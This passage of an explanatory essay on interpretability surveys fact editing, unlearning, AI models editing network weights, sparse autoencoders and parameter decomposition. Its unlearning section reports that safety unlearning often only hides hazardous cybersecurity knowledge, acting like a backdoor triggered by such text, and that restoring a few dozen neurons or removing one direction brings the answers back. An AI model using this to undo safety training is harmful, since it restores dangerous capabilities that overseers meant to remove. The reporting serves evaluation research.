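A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so an edit can usually use a less harmful direction. But in Oskin's small model, with 3,072 neurons per layer, an editor could hold at most 3,071 independent keys exactly fixed while changing the output for another. *AlphaEdit* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) takes roughly the approach in the last column, restricting each edit to directions that the sampled keys hardly use. This protects common knowledge best, but a rare fact missing from the sample could still end up in the position of (0, 1).

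### Which keys overlap

The worst overlap is between facts about the same subject. GPT models process text from left to right, so the activations at "Tower" can't depend on the words that follow. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower opened in" therefore produce the same key at that position, with an overlap of 1, and both get the new value. To limit the damage, ROME penalizes choices of v that change how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a". Meng and colleagues' benchmark, CounterFact, measures side effects mainly on other subjects, such as other landmarks in Paris, so an edit could score well and still damage what the model outputs about the tower's opening date.

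Similar relations also share neurons. *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons* reports that a neuron with a large contribution to "was created by" tends to have a large contribution to "was developed by" as well. If a program's creator and developer are different people, editing one fact can wrongly change the other. But the same overlap lets an edit carry over to a paraphrase. Without it, changing the answer to one wording would leave the old answer to the other. Editing works best when different wordings of one fact overlap heavily and different facts overlap very little, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Some researchers edit other units instead of neurons, such as components split out of the weights or units built as logical operations.

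### Locating a fact and editing it

The ROME paper used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. The model ran a prompt normally, then again with noise added to the subject's name so that it lost the answer. The experiment then restored one internal state at a time from the normal run to the noisy run and measured how far the answer recovered. The largest recoveries came from MLP layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject, so ROME edits there.

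The edits worked, but their success doesn't confirm that tracing had found where the facts were. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) edited facts at many layers and compared the results with the tracing effect for each fact at each layer. The tracing effect barely predicted how well an edit would work. Some layers were better places to edit regardless of the tracing results for the particular fact. This isn't very surprising, because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition can override an answer wherever it came from.

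More recent work is more encouraging about localisation. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares methods that look for components that preserve the model's output with those that look for a mechanism with predictable intermediate steps. In factual recall, one such mechanism works as a lookup table that retrieves facts about the subject. Edits confined to that mechanism held up better when the question's format changed, had fewer side effects and were harder to reverse by further training. The experiments used sports facts and the CounterFact dataset, on several models. Knowing where a fact is can therefore help, provided the method finds the part that retrieves the fact and not just a part that affects the answer.

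Another difficulty is that there may be several such parts. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies what it calls degenerate knowledge neurons, which are different sets of neurons that can each store the same fact. The fact remains available if only one set is removed, but removing them all damages the other facts they help store.

The facts that Shone and Dunlap traced through readable neurons were also spread out, and the model recalled them through several interpretable paths. Such a fact can pass the inspection test even if an editor can't change it in any single place, so they would need to check every path before calling an edit complete.

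### Facts and their consequences

Even when an edit replaces one association perfectly, the facts that follow from it depend on other parts of the model. If a country's capital changes, the answer to "Which country has this city as its capital?" should change too, and so should any answer that uses the capital as an intermediate step. A person usually works out these answers from the new fact, but a model may have learned each one separately, from sentences with different subjects and therefore different keys.

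Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, found that existing editing methods were not robust to two such changes, reversing a one-to-one relationship and replacing a word with a synonym. They also applied the standard method for locating facts to grammar, and traced whether a determiner is singular or plural to just two neurons. The method works equally well on "this" and "these", so it isn't detecting anything specific to knowledge. The patterns it locates depend partly on superficial cues, such as which words often occur together. Niu and colleagues conclude that the key-value account of facts is an oversimplification. That seems right if the account is meant as a theory of knowledge, but the arithmetic above still correctly describes what a rank-one edit does to a layer.

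*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) tested how 5,000 edits affected related facts. The main editing methods failed to make consistent changes to those facts, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them. The models could therefore use a new fact to some extent when it was in the prompt, but changing their weights to produce one new answer did not enable them to use the fact in the same way.

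### Damage that accumulates

Anyone maintaining a model would have many corrections to make, so a single edit is an unrealistic test. In the two-dimensional example, suppose an editor notices that the second key now gives the wrong output and restores it with the same formula, still with C as the identity. The repair moves the first key's output by (0, −0.64), which undoes 64 percent of the original edit. The editor could keep repairing the two keys in turn indefinitely, with each repair smaller than the last.

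Calculating both edits together avoids this. MEMIT, an extension of ROME by Meng's group, calculates thousands of edits at once and spreads them over several layers. In the example, a joint solution satisfies both requirements exactly but causes the −1.33 shift in the third key. Real corrections, however, arrive over months, so an editor can't calculate them all together.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful evaluation of realistic editing. Earlier studies had mostly tested edited models by teacher forcing, in which the evaluator feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks only whether it predicts the next token. This reveals most of a long answer to the model, as well as where the answer ends. When edited models had to write their own answers to ordinary questions, single edits succeeded 38.5 percent of the time, compared with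 96.8 percent in earlier reports. After 1,000 edits in sequence, the methods failed drastically.

Much of the apparent success of editing therefore came from how people measured it. Some of the 61.5 percent of edits counted as failures may still have had some effect, because a model can give the new answer and then continue with text that contradicts it. That is still a failure for someone who wants to correct a deployed model.

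### Knowledge that editing hides

Unlearning is a kind of editing that aims to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to break into computer systems. The usual test is whether the model's score on questions about that subject falls while its other scores stay the same. Shone and Dunlap examined public models on which other researchers had used unlearning and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

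凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Shone and Dunlap tested models after unlearning on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. When the models had to pick a letter from A to D, some scored close to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probability each model gave to the full text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

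Ranking four answers is easier than explaining how to carry out an attack, so this test doesn't measure how dangerous the models still are. It does show that the letter test can miss knowledge a model still has. The result is ambiguous for the other nine models, because their training may have either removed the knowledge or hidden it from this test too.

The study also found that in some models the hiding works much like a backdoor, where text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test worked this way. Four other methods, including TAR, seem to let the answer form in the middle layers and then suppress it near the output. They make neurons that are active on all text between 3 and 50 times as strong, or hundreds of times as strong in TAR's case. This involves few neurons, but it is hardly a local edit,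 since those neurons also help process everything else.

Reversing the changes was often easy. Each model had about 460,000 neurons, and restoring a few dozen to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place in several models. For two further methods, K-FADE and CUT, Shone and Dunlap removed a single direction from the activations, which raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. This is stronger evidence than the ranking test alone that the answers were still in the model, because such a small intervention could hardly have added them.

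Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger reached a similar conclusion by testing models' answers in an earlier experiment, which 凤凰网 also describes. In 2024 they retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models had supposedly lost, then tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first group. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning.

Unlearning can also remove too much. *FaithUn* (2025) is a benchmark with three sets of questions: paraphrases of the target fact, questions that need it as one step in a chain, and questions about other facts that have the same answer. The last set tests whether the model has just stopped giving that answer. For example, a model made to forget that someone was born in Paris could stop answering "Paris" altogether, which would pass a direct test but ruin its answers about France. Existing methods did not pass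 the benchmark. *FaithUn* proposes updating only the neurons that contribute to the target fact. This is sensible if the fact has its own neurons, but less so if it shares them with other facts.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a LessWrong post, argues that removing a capability was never likely to be easy. In this account, training compresses everything into whatever form helps prediction, so what people recognise as one capability isn't a separate module. Removing it properly would mean reorganising the rest of what the network has learned, and any method that avoids this only suppresses behaviour. The argument is plausible for broad skills but less convincing for isolated facts, because edits to the lookup mechanism in *Mechanistic Unlearning* did resist relearning.

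It may be easier to control where information goes during training. Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, point out that standard training can spread the memorisation of a particular text across any of a network's neurons. Their method reserves certain neurons for this memorisation, and switching them off removes it. The method requires deciding before training what one might later want to remove.

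### AI models as editors

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (November 2026) gave a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the raw weights of other networks and had it work out what the networks did, repair them or write new ones without running a training algorithm. In the best-known case, Astra changed 0.016 percent of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that this took 158 conversational turns and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service to recover.

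Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, objects that Qwen's problem was repeating itself until it ran out of tokens, not being bad at mathematics, and thinks a good human researcher could also have fixed it. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that some of the original experiments measured thousands of trials, while others relied on three or four correct answers.

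Later that month, *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the study's eight kinds of test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment, made more attempts on most tasks and added ten untrained networks as controls, all of which Claude recognised. Claude was good at finding structure but poor at guessing training data. Given the middle layers of three small language models, it found the attention head that copies repeated patterns in all 15 runs. It also said the training language was English in all 15, although one model had learned English, another Python code and the third romanised Japanese.

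The repairs to game-playing networks worked, but they were closer to replacing the learned program than to editing it. One network had to drive a car out of a valley and always pushed right, which never works because the engine is too weak. Claude received the network's 4,547 weights as text, the game's source code and a recording of one failed attempt, and had to propose an edit without testing it. Each of its five edits succeeded in at least 99.9 percent of 1,024 episodes, but each used a hidden unit to implement the textbook rule of pushing in whatever direction the car is already moving. Across this game and a lunar-landing game, nine of the ten repairs switched off the trained units, and the tenth overrode them.

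The Qwen experiment used the same model and benchmarks as the original. Claude could read and edit all 752 million weights, but it could not run the model directly or use gradients. To learn how the model behaved, it could request up to 10, 25 or 50 batches of 64 practice problems. Each batch returned scores, sample answers and the average activations in every layer, with answers that ran out of tokens separated from those that finished. The instructions did not mention looping, but in the first practice call of each run, Claude found that most answers repeated "Wait" until they reached the token limit.

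With 50 batches, Claude changed only 6,144 weights. It weakened the output for "Wait", strengthened the output for the marker that ends the model's reasoning, and multiplied all output scores by 0.68. The last change acts almost like raising the sampling temperature, which makes token choice more random, so Kundu also tested it alone. In the table, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

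| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers at the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, as Kundu measured it | 6.7% | 11.6% | 22.2% | 93.3% |
| Claude's edit, 10 batches | 51.4% | 67.4% | 48.9% | 39.1% |
| Claude's edit, 50 batches | 58.1% | 68.2% | 54.2% | 32.7% |
| Only the rescaling from the 50-batch edit | 20.9% | 39.4% | 52.2% | 79.0% |
| Astra's edit in the original study | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

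The rescaling accounts for 28 percent of the gain on MATH-500 and nearly all of it on IFEval. Changing the two kinds of token accounts for the rest. Goedecke's point also holds up, because every MATH-500 answer that the unedited model finished was correct. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Claude's edit lowered the score from 9.2 to 8.3 percent, a difference within the noise. Astra had found no useful edit for that model either.

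The experiment is an incomplete test of local editing. Qwen uses the same table of weights to read tokens and to produce them, so weakening "Wait" also changed how the model represents that word in its input. Looping had hurt the model's performance on all three benchmarks, so they are poorly suited to detecting any harm from the edit.

Claude and Astra also fixed the looping in different places. Astra subtracted a direction that the MLPs of layers 15 and 19 add to the residual stream. Claude considered such an internal edit but rejected it because it judged that the difference between looping and finished answers was mixed up with ordinary reasoning and problem difficulty. Kundu found that this difference was nearly perpendicular to the output directions Claude had edited. The success of either edit therefore doesn't show where the looping comes from, a limitation Hase and colleagues had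 identified for edits to facts.

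## Extracting features with sparse dictionaries

Astra reduced Qwen's looping by finding one direction in the activations and subtracting it. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find thousands or millions of such directions without targeting a particular problem. If the resulting list were perfect, someone editing a model could look up the right direction for each new problem instead of searching for it.

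### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary, a long list of entries that each have their own direction. The encoder turns a layer's activations x into one number per entry, and most of these numbers are zero:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + c_i)

Here w_i is the pattern that entry i responds to, and c_i is a constant. The resulting list of numbers is the sparse code. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions d_i of the active entries, starting from a fixed vector b:

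x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

If only the entries for "capital city" and "German" are active, at 2 and 1.5, the result is b plus twice the first direction plus 1.5 times the second. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the activations. Raising λ leaves fewer entries active and makes the reconstruction worse. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the largest activations.

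Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion sets of activations. In the 4,096-entry dictionary they studied most, they found several entries that were each specific to one property, had a matching effect on the output and corresponded to no single neuron.

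Here, 512 numbers can determine 4,096 unknowns only because nearly all the unknowns are zero. More powerful algorithms exist for this problem, but Bricken and colleagues preferred an encoder about as simple as an MLP layer, because a stronger one might recover features that the network itself couldn't access. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the network uses every feature the autoencoder finds.

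### Naming entries and steering with them

Language models label the dictionary entries, because a million entries are too many to label by hand. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. One model reads the passages that activate an entry most strongly and writes a description. A second model then tests the description by writing text that should activate the entry, picking out passages that do, or judging whether the description fits what the model being studied produces when it is steered with that entry.

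Ordinary prose makes these descriptions long and inconsistent. Boggust and colleagues replaced it with a small formal language whose basic terms have three levels of generality:

| Term | What it matches |
|---|---|
| [:symbol color:] | The exact string "color" |
| [:lexeme color:] | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| [:field color:] | Words for colours, such as "red" and "blue" |

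Terms can follow one another, so a political title followed by a last name describes an entry for politicians' names. They can also be restricted to a context, so that a colour term matches "Green Party" but not "green apple". On entries from GPT-2 and Gemma 2, these descriptions were about as accurate as prose and shorter, with a median length of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139 for two prose methods. They also made it easier to recognise entries with the same function. But the descriptions cover only the text that activates an entry, so they would miss what connects the two triggers of the "John" neuron.

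Researchers can also steer a model with an entry's direction. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* demonstrates this on SDXL-Turbo, an image generator. One of the generator's layers represents the layout of a picture as a 16 by 16 grid of patches. Goodfire trained a dictionary of 10,240 entries on this layer and built a canvas on which users paint, drag or erase concepts patch by patch. The generator then produces an image from the edited activations.

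Some entries combined well with things they had not been painted on before. Adding "fighting" between two animals made them turn to face each other and bare their teeth. An entry for putting one's hands on one's face in distress made monkeys hold their faces with paws rather than human hands, and it also worked on the blocky arms of Minecraft characters. These examples are encouraging evidence that entries can be recombined, but Goodfire selected them and doesn't report how often such edits fail or what else they change.

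The tool mostly works with groups of dictionary entries, because hundreds of entries are active across one image. An algorithm finds groups of entries that tend to occur in the same places, usually three to eight groups per image. No single entry represented a whole cat's head. Combining entries for eyes, fur and other details produced one, but the strongest of these entries produced a different creature when used alone.

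### Splitting and absorption

The cat's head is an example of feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides a general concept among several narrower entries. Splitting becomes more common as dictionaries grow. A small dictionary may have one entry for mathematics, while a larger one has separate entries for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one dictionary with separate entries for tokens starting with "L" and "l". Splitting does little harm if a researcher can find all the narrower entries, and these are sometimes more useful than a single general one.

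A dictionary can also merge concepts that the network represents separately. If red triangles are common enough, training favors a single "red triangle" entry over separate "red" and "triangle" entries because fewer entries need to be active at once. The dictionary would then resemble the sixteen-neuron code from the first section, even if the network used the eight-neuron one.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose that the network has a direction s for "starts with S" and a perpendicular direction t for the word "short", both of length 1. The token "sun" produces the activations s, and "short" produces s + t. Two dictionaries can rebuild both tokens perfectly:

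| | Separate entries | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of entry 1 | s | s |
| Direction of entry 2 | t | (s + t)/√2 |
| Active on "sun" | Entry 1 | Entry 1 |
| Active on "short" | Entries 1 and 2 | Entry 2 only |
| Total activity on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, but the one with absorption has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The encoder can easily keep entry 1 inactive on "short". If entry 1 computes ReLU(s · x − t · x), it outputs 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". Anyone who looks at its strongest examples will still label it "starts with S".

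Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on four artificial features to check this. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. They then made one feature, present in 5 percent of inputs, occur only with another, present in 25 percent. The dictionary absorbed the general feature into the specific one, as in the table. At these rates, absorption cuts the average number of active entries for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25, so a better training algorithm would only find this solution more reliably.

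They found the same pattern in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Entry 6510 seemed to detect tokens starting with S, but it did not activate on "short", while entry 1085 did. Entry 1085's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as entry 6510's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating entry 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to give the first letter of "short". When they removed the "starts with S" component from entry 1085 before ablating it, most of that effect disappeared.

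An editor who switched off entry 6510 to remove "starts with S" from this model would therefore miss "short", and switching off the entry for "short" would also remove information about its spelling. The gaps could be more serious for an auditor, because an entry that seems to track deceptive behaviour might not activate in exactly the cases that have their own entry. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and it was worse in larger and sparser ones.

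### Nested and hierarchical dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss to penalize gaps in what general entries cover. Their dictionary of 65,536 entries contains four smaller ones, each nested in the next. The first 2,048 entries are trained to reconstruct the activations on their own, as are the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss sums the errors from all five reconstructions.

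In the example above, suppose "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is not. When the token is "short", an active "starts with S" entry leaves only t unexplained, so the squared error is 1. If that entry has a gap there, both s and t are missing and the squared error is 2. Unless λ is large, this extra error outweighs the small saving in activity.

With an average of 40 active entries per token in Gemma 2 2B, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary of the same kind. It used an average of one entry for each first letter instead of three. Ablating its entries for one class also did less damage to classifiers for other classes, which is closer to what someone editing the model needs. However, the nested dictionary explained 70 percent of the variation in the activations instead of 72, and took about 50 percent longer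 to train.

Other designs build in the hierarchy explicitly. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) combines a small dictionary of general concepts with sub-dictionaries for their more specific versions, only a few of which run on any input. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, point out that a parent and child entry can be unrelated in meaning even if the child is active only when the parent is. They add a condition on how the two jointly reconstruct the activations, and report that their method finds parent–child pairs much better than earlier ones.

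The best independent comparison suggests that the problem is smaller but not solved. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tested six designs on three image encoders, but did not include Tree SAE. Even in ordinary dictionaries, some entries formed sensible groups, but most hierarchies had only two levels. A nested design that varies the number of active entries, instead of the size of the dictionary, did best. On one encoder, it placed 1,147 entries at the third level or deeper, compared with 80 for the ordinary dictionary and no more than about three for the others.

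Some of its groups were odd but understandable. One put angels with birds, probably because of their wings, and another put swimming pools with billiard tables because the encoder was trained on captions containing the word "pool". The explicitly hierarchical design produced less sensible groups. Its parent features were reliably active with their children, but the children were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning.

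Grandien and colleagues also identified a "soft" form of absorption, in which the parent feature stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. Nested dictionaries remained prone to it. An auditor who relies on an activation threshold might therefore miss the general concept in the clearest examples of a specific one. The researchers suggest that a less sparse dictionary with consistent parent features could be more useful than a sparser one without them, which seems right for most editing.

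### Linking entries into circuits

A dictionary describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the next layer uses them. A transcoder is a similar network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a few active entries. In the version in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), an entry reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This avoids a long chain of near-identical entries when a feature persists through several layers.

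Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The largest replacement model for an 18-layer transformer chose the same next token as the original about half the time. The test left out easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on all text could be higher. But errors build up from layer to layer, and a model that differs this often can't substitute for the original.

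To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the exact error at each layer and position. They also hold fixed how much each position attends to the others. The corrected model then gives the same output as the original, and the input to each entry is a sum of contributions from earlier ones:

contribution = activation of the earlier entry × weight between the two

An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". Arrows run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to entries for writing each word's first letter in the right position, and from those entries to entries for writing "DAG". Other entries indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym.

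The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it affects where the model attends, which the method takes as given and doesn't explain. The errors are another gap, because they have arrows going out but none coming in, so any computation that passes through them has no visible cause in the graph. Correcting the output also doesn't guarantee that the mechanism is right. To check the mechanism, the team changed the activity of entries in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions, which mostly matched.

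The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers then group related entries by hand. Alternatives to transcoders include circuits made of neurons, which avoid the reconstruction error, and components split from the weights.

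### Dictionaries trained on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method for finding learned features should find few in it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many cases, especially with the larger models, automatically generated descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

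This is probably because text already consists of distinct, mostly rare items. A random network scrambles its input but still gives the same word similar activations each time, so the dictionary can contain a feature that accurately detects "serendipitous" even though the network has learned nothing about the word. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell to near chance.

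The entries did differ in later layers. Those in trained models tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those in random models mostly still responded to one token or a few. So the descriptions may be accurate in both cases, but a dictionary's high average score doesn't show that its entries reflect anything the network learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such results to a 2009 experiment in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show responses to human emotions. It recommends also running every method on a suitably randomised network. This would catch many false discoveries, but several incompatible explanations could still fit a trained network equally well.

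*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) distinguished a trained GPT-2 from a random one by training dictionaries on each several times from different random starting points. A large share of the entries reappeared across runs for the trained model, but few did for the random one. Automatic descriptions could score highly for both models, so checking whether an entry reappears is a useful addition to scoring its description.

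### Comparisons with simple baselines

Another control randomizes the dictionary instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In tests of identifying concepts from five entries, these dictionaries did only 3 to 8 percent worse than fully trained ones. A version that allowed small changes to the random directions reconstructed activations about as well as a fully trained dictionary, and sometimes better. Good reconstruction and concept detection therefore don't show that the network itself uses the learned directions.

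Ordinary probes are also hard to beat when labelled examples are available. In Chanin's first-letter test, no dictionary entry performed as well as a probe trained directly on the activations. The comparison matters less to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for, since a probe needs a concept and labels in advance. But it suggests that a dictionary is better for discovering a concept than for detecting it reliably afterwards.

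*Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering Gemma 2 9B, based on ratings from the AxBench benchmark. This weakens the claim that dictionaries are generally poor at steering. But a rating of how strongly a concept appears can't replace a full test of off-target effects, which were large in the experiments by Mueller and colleagues.

Choosing the right entry is part of the difficulty. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared two scores for choosing entries that matter to a task, a coefficient and an attribution. For the entries with the largest coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of steering. It had the wrong sign in 21 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the setting, so an editor relying on it would have pushed the model the wrong way. The attribution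 had the right sign for at least 712 of the 756 task–entry pairs chosen with it, even under strong steering. Some disappointing results may therefore reflect how researchers chose entries as well as the dictionaries themselves.

### Different runs, different entries

Training the same autoencoder twice can produce noticeably different dictionaries. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) cites earlier work in which only about 30 percent of the entries in large dictionaries matched across runs. Its own dictionary, which had 15 entries for types of reasoning, matched 93.3 percent of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, adds that frequent entries with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare or context-dependent ones vary much more. This is a problem because people often want large dictionaries in order to find rare features.

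*Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the variation between runs to the encoder and decoder being free to develop separately, and finds that aligning them during training makes dictionaries considerably more consistent. It also warns that another method appeared stable because every run started with the same values. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested dictionaries may still learn different features in each run.

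An entry that appears in only one run could still be useful if steering with it has a predictable effect. Disagreement between runs is a bigger problem for claiming that the entry is part of the network, or for counting the network's features.

### Structure that a list leaves out

A dictionary treats activations as a sum of separate directions, but different circuits may divide the same activations in different ways. For example, a model might represent a thousand animals in fifty dimensions, with directions for attributes such as size and furriness. A circuit that retrieves facts about elephants would read the elephant direction, while one that estimates whether something will fit through a door would read the size direction, which the model also uses for furniture.

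The door circuit has to connect to a thousand entries if the dictionary lists animals, and the elephant circuit has to connect to fifty if it lists attributes. The dictionary can't include both lists at full strength, because each already accounts for all of the activations and their total would be twice as large as it should be. Even if only the attributes are basic and "elephant" is shorthand for a combination of them, an editor who wants to correct a fact about elephants still needs to find that combination.

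Some concepts also need more than one dimension. A model can arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, and seven separate entries would leave out their order. Goodfire has developed a method that decomposes activations into subspaces instead of single directions. In the vision models it studied, most concepts were multidimensional, and the subspaces explained the activations better and allowed finely graded steering.

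This may also explain some of the disagreement between runs. There are many ways to cover a circle with a few directions, so two dictionaries could contain different entries and still describe the same circle. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* supports this idea, since it found that subspaces can reappear even when their individual entries don't. The addressable part would then be the subspace, and an editor would also have to choose a position within it, for example to change Monday to Tuesday in a subspace that represents the day of the week.

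## Splitting a network's weights into components

A dictionary describes a network's activations, not the weights that compute them. Someone who steers with a dictionary entry for German still doesn't know which weights produced that direction or which later weights act on it. Transcoders come closer to explaining what the weights do, but they imitate an MLP layer with a wider network of a different design, which could compute the right output in a way that the original layer could not.

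Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. Adding together any subset of these parts gives weights that the same network could have had, so the method doesn't need a separate replacement model. It also works the same way on attention and MLP layers, whereas activation-based methods have struggled with attention.

### From attributions to adversaries

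*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defined a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of its behaviour on each input, over the whole training set. Its method used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output (its attribution), then kept only the few with the highest attributions.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists several problems with the older method. Each component was as large as the whole network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the memory. Researchers had to decide in advance how many components an input should use, and the method found the right answer only within a narrow range of settings. It also relied on gradient attributions, which are often poor estimates of what happens when a part is removed. The new method splits each weight matrix into much smaller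 pieces and measures a piece's importance by removing pieces in random amounts. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including some that the older method could hardly handle.

Randomly removing components seldom finds the most damaging combination, which became a problem when the team moved on to language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added an adversary that searches for such combinations. They call the resulting method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, and used it to decompose the layers of a small but complete language model.

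### How VPD divides a matrix

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix, like the one ROME adds to a weight matrix to change a fact. It reads the input x along the direction v_c and writes along the direction u_c, so it contributes u_c (v_c · x) to the output. Δ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of these pieces. Training keeps Δ small and treats it as unnecessary on every input. A matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

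Suppose x contains two numbers, one for "red" and one for "square", and W copies both unchanged. W then splits into a red piece, which reads and writes along (1, 0), and a square piece, which reads and writes along (0, 1). A red circle (1, 0) needs only the red piece, a blue square (0, 1) needs only the square piece, and a red square (1, 1) needs both.

A second network predicts how important each piece is at each token, as a number g_c from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies every piece by a mask:

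m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

The number r_c can be anything from 0 to 1. If g_c is 1, the mask is 1 and the piece stays. If g_c is 0, the mask equals r_c, so the piece could stay, disappear or shrink by any amount in between. The model's output should stay nearly the same in every case.

This is much stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces together. In the example, a third piece that reads along (0.5, 0.5) and writes (1, 1) would reproduce a red square by itself, so every input would need only one piece. A sparse dictionary can benefit from this kind of merging. But the red and square pieces would then count as unimportant for a red square, and the masks could leave them on. With the red piece on, the output would be (2, 1), and with both on it would be (2, 2). Δ would cancel the excess if it were always present, but the masks can remove Δ too. The merged piece therefore fails the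 test, while the original two pieces still pass.

Nobody can try every combination of masks. Training instead uses some random values of r_c and some that the adversary chooses, by gradient ascent, to change the output as much as possible. The full loss is:

loss = ½ adversarial error + ½ random error + λ₁ Σ g_c^p + λ₂ Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c) + λ₃ ‖Δ‖²

Both errors are KL divergences, which measure how far the masked model's next-token probabilities are from the original's and equal 0 when the two agree. The third term penalises importance, with an exponent p that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training to bring the penalty closer to a count of the important pieces.

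The fourth term discourages a single piece from taking part in two unrelated computations. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some pieces seemed to do this, with one computation when v_c · x was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative, rather like the two poles of a neuron. The ordinary importance penalty does not favor splitting such pieces. In the new term, s_c is roughly the number of tokens in a batch on which the piece matters. One piece that matters on 32 tokens adds about 161 to the term, while two pieces that matter on 16 tokens each add about 131 together, so the term favors the split.

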